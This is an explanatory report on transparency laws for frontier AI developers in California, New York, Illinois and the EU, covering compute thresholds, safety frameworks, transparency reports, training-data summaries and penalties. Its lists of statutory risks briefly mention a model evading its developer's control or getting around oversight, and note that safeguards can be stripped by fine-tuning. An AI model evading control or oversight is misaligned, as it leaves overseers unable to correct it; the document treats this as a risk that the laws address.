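# Transparency requirements for AI developers

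## What is a transparency requirement for AI developers?

A transparency requirement for AI developers obliges companies that build AI models to give specified information about a model or their own practices to a specified audience at a specified time. A model is the trained program that powers a product such as a chatbot. The information can concern the data used to train the model, its dangerous abilities, the company's precautions against theft, or an accident after release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such requirements for developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, and the European Union has a broader set. Companies voluntarily published some of the same information for years before any law required it, though some published much more than others.

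### Six choices

Transparency requirements for AI developers can differ greatly. One might require a company to post a public web page, while another might require it to send a confidential summary to a state agency every three months. Requirements vary in who must disclose, what they must disclose, to whom, when, in what form, and who checks the disclosure.

AB 2013, a 2024 California law on training data, is a simple example. The answers below are based on a legislative digest on the website of CalMatters, a California news organisation.

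| Choice | Answer in AB 2013 |
|---|---|
| Who discloses | The developer of a generative AI system released since 2022 and available to Californians |
| What | Documentation about the data the developer used for training |
| To whom | The public |
| When | By 1 January 2026, and after that before each new system or substantial modification becomes available |
| In what form | A posting on the developer's own website |
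| Who checks | In practice, readers, who cannot see the data |

The last row is the weak one because the developer writes the page and readers have nothing to compare it with. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that outsiders may be unable to observe even the size of a training set. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint about SB 53, California's later law on frontier models, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state Attorney General's suspicions.

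The developer is usually the one required to disclose, but a developer that lets anyone download its model may know little about how people use it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the sites hosting such models could report downloads and queries instead. They also name five subjects where they think more disclosure would help most: how the developer acquired its data, its safety practices, its security practices, its testing before release, and the model's effects once people use it.

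The same group would often prioritize disclosure to the public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens tend to notice technological harms early and governments have few people to look for them. Developers could share sensitive commercial details with a government alone, provided it can keep them safe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that a company uses only internally, for which choosing between these audiences is difficult. It sorts the relevant facts into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each, whether in public documents or in private reports to regulators.

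A disclosure can also reach its audience without helping it much. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Only 28% of the users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy people. The researchers recruited through an online panel and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public. But the gap is wide and fits their explanation that builders have the most influence over which documents get made.

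A transparency requirement can cover only what a developer is able to know at the time. A company can estimate its computing bill before training starts, but it can test the finished model only afterwards, and it learns how people use the model later still. If a law covers only models with more than a certain number of users, a developer won't know that the law applies until after release, when it is too late to keep careful records of how it gathered the data. A document that a company writes only once also becomes outdated as the system changes. Smith and colleagues also point to an audit of more than 32,000 model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside their models, which found the information uneven and often missing.

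### What the term leaves out

People use "transparency" to mean several related things. It can mean explaining a single decision, such as why a bank's software rejected a loan application. It can also mean labelling or watermarking a picture to show that a machine made it. Neither reveals how a company tested its model or what it would do if the tests went badly.

Transparency is easy to confuse with the open release of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and study it in depth, which makes some kinds of safety research possible. But the download doesn't include an account of where the training data came from or which risks the developer looked for. Bommasani and colleagues treat openness and transparency as separate but correlated. In 2024, developers of open-weight models disclosed more on average, especially about how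 they built the models, but an open release doesn't guarantee such disclosure. The European Commission (2025) also distinguishes the two in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. To qualify for the exemptions for open models, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture, capabilities and limitations.

### Models, weights and the compute line

Whether a developer must disclose information under frontier AI laws depends mostly on how much computing went into its model.

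A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into pieces called tokens that are often about the length of a short word, and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes a weight as something that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". In training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

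Developers cannot determine what a model can do from those numbers alone, so they run evaluations, which are tests of the model's abilities or behavior. An evaluation might ask the model hard virology questions or have it try to break into a practice computer network. Results come only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Lawmakers wanted a measure that a company could know in advance, and many chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. A compute threshold is a cutoff on that number. The US state laws set it at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU sets it at 10^25, where it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties for the developer.

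For some large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every weight acts on every token, the Commission's guidelines give an approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work done per weight and token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the correction takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

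6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which puts it a fifth above the US line and twelve times above the European one. With 410 billion parameters and the same data, the answer would be 9.8 × 10^25, and the developer would fall outside the US definition. A company planning a model of about this size has some room to choose which side it lands on.

The estimate is also imprecise. The European Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30%, so 1.2 × 10^26 could mean anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, a range that includes the US threshold. A "sparse" model uses only some of its parameters on each token. If it used a tenth of them, a model with the same 500 billion parameters would need only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

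A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines give the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same speed and utilisation, the 500-billion-parameter model would need about 67 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 100,000 chips. This method matters for checking because the data centre's operator can see the chips running without the developer's help.

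A rule must also specify which operations to count. California adds later fine-tuning and other material modifications to the original training run. The Commission also counts the computing used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even data that is discarded, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Because of this last exclusion, a small model can gain considerable ability from a large one and still have a low count.

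Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) defends training compute as a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. In May 2025, it extrapolated from trends to project that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Unless lawmakers raise the threshold, rules that use it will soon cover many more models.

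Bommasani and colleagues are less supportive of using training compute to decide which developers to cover. It doesn't measure how widely people use a model, and developers now get much of their improvement by using more computing power when the model answers rather than when it trains. They would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look.

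### The information gap

The main argument for these duties is that developers know much more about their models than the people who use or regulate them. A frontier developer has its own test results, records of misuse and expectations for its next model. A hospital that buys software built on one of its models has almost none of this information, and the legislators who might write rules for those models have little more. Voluntary publication had not closed the gap by June 2025, when the California Report appeared. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on what they disclose. The average score was 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for effects after release.

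The paper also argues from history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed doubt. The first US rule, in 1966, required only a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous", at a time when the companies held much of the evidence for a stronger warning. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Some people who commented on the draft objected that AI companies volunteer far more than tobacco or oil companies did, and the paper says it is not suggesting that the motives are alike. The cases are best read as evidence that a company has a reason to withhold data when it profits from a product and holds the best data on its dangers, whether or not it acts on that reason.

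The gap makes it hard for governments to decide when to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. A disclosure duty is supposed to ease the dilemma because it commits a government to fairly little and produces the evidence that later rules would need. For this reason, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53's measures "evidence-generating".

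The California Report describes this approach as "trust but verify." Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, are trusted to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them. Verification comes from government bodies, independent evaluators with legal protection for their research, and employees who can report misconduct without losing their jobs.

The formula needs its second half because a company can only disclose what it knows. If nobody at the developer has looked for a danger, even an honest report will omit it, and with a technology this new that must happen fairly often. Outside testers can check for dangers the company did not look for. Disclosure can also become a substitute for action, when a company publishes its document and changes nothing. Some scholars call this "transparency washing." Bommasani and colleagues answer that publication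 lets journalists, researchers and officials apply pressure together, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use what they receive. That seems right, but the benefit then depends on people whom the requirement does not bind.

Critics also object that mandatory disclosure might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, slow companies down, or, in the United States, violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. The California authors reply that the industry discloses so little that it could disclose more without sacrificing much else. Companies already produce much of the information for internal use, and publishing what competitors already know would do them little harm. The California authors also read First Amendment precedents as favouring mandates that cover "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and are not unduly burdensome. Their claim that companies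 could disclose more with little sacrifice is plausible for, say, a summary of test results, but it is less help in deciding whether to publish a particular item. They would themselves withhold details of a specific vulnerability until the people who can fix it have been notified.

### From voluntary documents to statutes

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard account of a model's intended uses and measured performance. It was a professional norm that no regulator enforced. In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including a commitment to publish reports on their models. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies signed them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington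 think tank CSIS. The signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they handle severe risks and to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

California tried to go much further that year. SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and its sponsor wanted developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. CSIS counts this "kill switch" among the bill's most controversial provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also commissioned the group that wrote the California Report.

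Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months after the report. A California State Assembly committee analysis had described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and as relying on transparency to secure safety. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, California's legislators moved from promises to law because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

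## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same things of frontier developers, often in the same words. California's SB 53 came first, and legislators in the other two states copied most of its definitions and duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a "core regulatory template". A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a large developer must also publish a safety framework, its written account of how it handles severe risks. The laws differ mainly in when they take effect, whether companies must register, and who can add new rules.

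New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), although Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027. California's SB 53 names no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule, although CSIS gives January 2027.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Because beginning to train is enough, some of the law's duties can apply to a company months before it has a product to sell. A big company also can't avoid the second tier by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary, since affiliates'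 revenue counts.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The model must contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
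- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, and it doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, the harm falls outside the definition however many people are hurt, because it comes neither from a single incident nor through one of the three routes. A developer could leave this problem out of its framework and still comply with SB 53.

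### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the statute as AGORA reproduces it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

1. how it uses national, international and industry standards;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them;
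3. the mitigations it applies in response to those tests;
4. how it reviews the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
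9. the internal governance that makes staff follow all this;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

California's statute lists the subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide what to say about each. It does not specify which biology test a developer must run, what score is too high, or when the developer must hold a model back. One developer might set its threshold at a model that helps a novice reproduce a known pathogen. Another might set a much higher threshold, such as a model that helps an expert design a new pathogen. Both would satisfy the statute's threshold requirement.

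A developer must comply with its own framework, so a developer that breaks a promise in it breaks the law, even though no law required that particular promise. By contrast, companies could ignore the voluntary documents they published before 2026 without legal consequences. Unfortunately, the duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for four weeks, anyone with access to the records can tell whether they did, but it is hard to see how a company could ever breach a promise to conduct "appropriate" testing.

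The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this lets a developer act on a change before disclosing it. It could raise a risk threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The transparency report due on the day of release might reveal some of this, but the developer could wait another four weeks to give its reasons.

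### The transparency report

The second document is a report that every frontier developer must publish on its website on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer below the revenue threshold has to include only seven items, most of which would appear on an ordinary product page anyway: the company's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

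A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- what else it did to follow its framework for this model.

These summaries contain nearly all the safety information in the report, and the law sets no minimum length or level of detail for them. A developer could arguably cover the first three in one sentence, saying that it tested for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, found no threshold crossed, and used one outside evaluator. SB 53 encourages developers to match the best industry practice but doesn't require it. A company that already publishes a system card, a longer account of a model's testing and behaviour, can put the required information there. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, within limits.

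Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count. So the company can send a model to testers without publishing anything, which seems sensible, since their findings are supposed to go into the report. A model that never leaves the company needs no public report, but a large developer must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

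The report need not include the model's size, anything about its training data, or the amount of computing used to train it. That amount determines whether the law applies, so a reader who suspects that a company has wrongly treated itself as exempt can't check by comparing its report with other companies' reports.

### False statements and fines

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban seems to cover blog posts and interviews too, since it isn't limited to the documents the law requires. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely calls a model safe after almost no testing would be acting in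 good faith, but the statement might well be unreasonable and so not exempt.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. They apply to companies that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. For a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. But the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a long-running breach might cost several times the maximum.

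The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish its seven items and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause provides no fine for failing to do either. New York and Illinois copied this gap.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
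| Framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| General power to write rules | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

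New York's law closely resembles California's SB 53 because the state rewrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul had criticised the first version for lacking "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and agreed with the legislature that it would amend the bill. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which repealed and replaced the original text.

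A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" the ten subjects, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. A vague framework that complies in California could therefore fall short in New York, if the state's lawyers choose to enforce the difference in wording. New York also limits its law to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition that a model available online across the country would surely meet. The law exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

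The larger difference from California's law is that New York's new office can write rules. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples include information about what happens after a critical safety incident, and a duty to send frameworks to the office. So New York could require, say, fuller test results without passing a new statute, as California would have to. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade and may seek the same role in AI.

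How much the office can do will depend partly on its staff, and it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a stricter successor that has already been proposed, with state-licensed audits and possible limits on developers' computing resources.

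Registration reveals little about AI. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office can fine it $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which a company with half a billion dollars in revenue could easily afford. But the office must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a missing name would be easy to notice.

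Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois has a similar registration system, with yearly renewal. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) also requires large developers to put the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to help people verify claims about models. A researcher could then collect many companies' summaries automatically, though software can't compare test results that a summary leaves out. The biggest addition is an annual independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028.

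In Illinois, the transparency report requirement applies from 1 January 2027, but the framework requirement doesn't start until 1 January 2028. For a year, large developers must therefore summarise the assessments they conducted under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require them to have. This probably matters little in practice, because a company of that size is likely to already have a framework for California.

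### A worked example

Suppose a company earns $600 million in 2026, up from $400 million in 2025. In late 2026 it begins training a model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations by the approximation for dense models, which is three times the threshold. The company has engineers working on the model in New York and Chicago, and releases the model to the public in March 2027.

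The company became a frontier developer when it began training. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, because the revenue test uses the "preceding calendar year", which is then 2026. California's law has no grace period, so the company needs a published framework that day, quite possibly before it has finished calculating its 2026 revenue.

| By when | California | New York | Illinois |
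|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Framework on its website | Framework on its website; disclosure statement and share of costs | Disclosure statement and fee |
| Release in March 2027 | Transparency report with seven items and four summaries | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries |
| 1 January 2028 | Yearly review of the framework | Yearly review of the framework | Framework; renewed disclosure statement; annual audits begin |
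| 1 January 2029 | Yearly review | Yearly review; renewed disclosure statement | Yearly review; renewed disclosure statement |

In all three states, the developer must also make confidential disclosures, including regular summaries of the risks from internal use and prompt reports of critical safety incidents. If the developer had no staff or computers in New York, and the model first became available there in March, the state's statute would seem to allow it to register just before release.

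Because the laws overlap, compliance is easier than it looks from the table. A company could use one framework in all three states if it were detailed enough for New York, and one transparency report if it included machine-readable summaries. The company would mainly have to keep track of the different registration dates.

If the company published no transparency report in March, it could owe up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total, which is 0.5% of its revenue. If it also published no report for its next model, the maximum for that model would be $1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois, or $7 million in total, about 1.2% of its revenue. Neither sum seems large enough to deter a company that badly wanted to hide something, although a lawsuit by an attorney general would also bring bad publicity and a demand for documents.

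Suppose that in August 2027 the company trains the model further and makes it much better at programming. If this makes it a "substantially modified version", the company must issue another report. But the company describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough under the sixth subject of its framework, so it has considerable influence over how often it reports.

Small changes to the facts would remove most or all of these duties. If the company had earned $450 million in 2026, it would only have to provide the seven-item report when it released the model and report critical safety incidents. It would not need a framework or registration, and it could not be fined for failing to provide the seven-item report. If it had the original revenue but used only 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under any of the three laws, even if its model were just as capable.

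### How many models the laws reach

Few models have clearly exceeded the three states' threshold of 10^26 operations. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three as of May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU applies its strictest duties and the three states apply none. By that count, about one in six models above the EU threshold also exceeds the states' threshold.

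The laws probably cover more than the three models in the CSIS count. Epoch AI had projected about 30 by the start of 2027, and a jump from three to 30 in eight months would be remarkable. Outsiders can count only the models whose training compute they can estimate, and developers don't have to publish it. Chip Dispatch names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that must register in New York, but the CSIS count includes no Anthropic model. The count is best read as a minimum from the spring of 2026. The lists of registered developers in New York and Illinois should show more clearly which companies think the laws apply to them, though they won't include any company that wrongly thinks it is exempt.

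SB 53's seven-item report and its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk apply to frontier developers of any size, though CSIS also describes the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. That description is nearly right in practice, because smaller frontier developers have so few duties under the law and face no fine.

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that appeared in January 2025, was the example that most worried legislators. It reportedly cost about $6 million, although CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model's outputs, if they cost at least $5 million in computing. New York's legislators dropped this provision. CSIS suggests they probably did so because other techniques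 that the bill didn't name could also produce small and powerful models.

Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 would instead cover developers based on their spending, if they spent over $5 million on computing for the model in question and over $100 million on models in total during the previous 12 months. This would cover a cheap model that came out of an expensive research programme. But a company's spending on experiments is at least as hard for outsiders to check as its operation count, and the dollar thresholds would need regular updates as computing gets cheaper.

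Modified models are another gap. A person is a frontier developer in California or New York only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training uses far less than that, so it appears to have no obligations under either law. The original developer's published report describes the model with its safeguards in place.

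The revenue test also has a gap, because it doesn't count money from investors. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train one of the most capable models in the world and sell almost nothing in its first year. It would then count as a small developer and could release the model with a seven-item report. The test has a good purpose, to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department. But a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can surely afford to write a safety framework, so the argument for exempting it seems weak to me, both in the original laws and in those that copy them.

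When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted by CSIS). SB 53 still uses the same 10^26 threshold, but legislators acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need more legislation. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to propose a plan to the legislature if that happened, but legislators removed that provision.

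The enacted version relies on a yearly review instead. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These two aims partly conflict, because a company knows its computing budget in advance but outsiders can't see it. The department can only make recommendations, and changing the definitions would take another statute.

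### Training data and AB 2013

None of the three frontier laws requires a developer to describe its training data. California does so separately in AB 2013, which has no compute or revenue threshold. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) reproduces the current text, which calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets with twelve kinds of information:

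| Subject | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; when the data were collected, and whether collection continues |
| Contents | The number of data points, for which general ranges are enough; the types of data points or labels |
| Legal status | Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent; whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
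| Use | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them; when it first used them; whether it used synthetic data |

California's AB 2013 applies to free services as well as paid ones. It exempts systems whose only purpose is to ensure security and integrity or to fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. Its definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data*.

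Suppose two people take a downloadable model with 7 billion parameters, train it further on 20,000 pages of recipes and offer the result free as a cooking assistant. At 1,000 tokens a page, their training takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, roughly one hundred-millionth of the frontier threshold, so SB 53 would not apply to them. But if their changes to the model are substantial, AB 2013 requires them to post a page about their data before Californians can use the assistant. They could probably write it in an afternoon, since they know exactly where the recipes came from.

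The same page is harder for a large developer to write and may give readers less information. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the bill's main sponsor, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services", according to Perkins Coie. But several of the twelve items need little more than a yes or no. Any company that trains on a broad collection of web pages will have to answer that its data include copyrighted material and personal information, and so will its competitors. Answers about sources and licences could distinguish one developer from another, but a developer can try to answer those items with a phrase such as "publicly available web data". The section sets no penalty of its own for publishing a page that is too vague or for not publishing one.

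## What do the European Union and other jurisdictions require?

The European Union requires more information about AI models than California, New York or Illinois, and from many more developers. But most of it goes to a regulator or to companies that build products on the model. Developers have to publish little beyond a summary of their training data.

### Two tiers of model

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. It calls a company that puts a model on the European market a "provider". The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which is a thousandth of the US threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

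Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026:

1. keep technical documentation, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
2. give information to "downstream" companies, which build the model into their own products;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting website owners' refusals to let others mine their content;
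4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Models with systemic risk form the upper tier. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less. A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Designation lets the EU regulate a dangerous model that took less computation to train, which the US state laws cannot do.

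*Article 55*, from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, also requires providers in this tier to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Systemic risk is much broader than the "catastrophic risk" of the US laws. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm comes from the model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. It could well cover the chatbot that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice, which California's definition leaves out.

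The company in the earlier worked example, which begins a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in late 2026, would pass the EU threshold about a thirtieth of the way through. It can work this out before it starts, and the Act gives it two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will pass the threshold, so the notice may well be due before training begins. If the same company had earned only $450 million, or had stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have avoided most or all of its duties in the three states but none of its duties in Europe.

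The EU's rules are also weak on modified models. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute.

### Which information goes to whom

Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the first two documents. Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the list for the AI Office and national authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* has the shorter list for downstream companies. The table compares both lists with what the Act requires a provider to publish.

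| Information | Authorities, on request | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Training data | Type, origin, amount, and how the provider obtained and selected them | Type, origin and curation | Summary |
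| Main design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute, training time and energy use | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation results | Yes, with a detailed account of methods if the model poses systemic risk | Enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | No |

Suppose a small firm uses a large developer's model to summarise patients' notes for hospitals. The EU's AI Act entitles the firm to information it needs, such as how long a document the model can read and what the model tends to get wrong. The Act doesn't entitle the firm to know how much computing the developer used to train the model. The developer may also protect its trade secrets, which probably makes some of its answers rather general. The hospital and its patients have no right to see the documentation that the developer prepares for the firm or for regulators.

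Training compute is more useful to the authorities. Californian transparency reports need not state it, but the AI Office can ask for it, the training time and the number of parameters, and check whether the three figures are consistent. The Office would still have to learn some other way about a developer that never identified itself as a provider.

Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This spares a small developer from writing hundreds of pages, but it leaves unclear how much is enough. The Code of Practice is supposed to settle much of that.

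### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, but signatories can use it to show that they meet them. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have accepted the Code as adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

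The main tool in the transparency chapter is the Model Documentation Form, a questionnaire that combines the two annexes. It covers the model's general properties, distribution and licences, intended use, training process, training data, computing and energy. Each field is marked for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies or more than one of these, so a provider can fill in one form and send each recipient the relevant parts.

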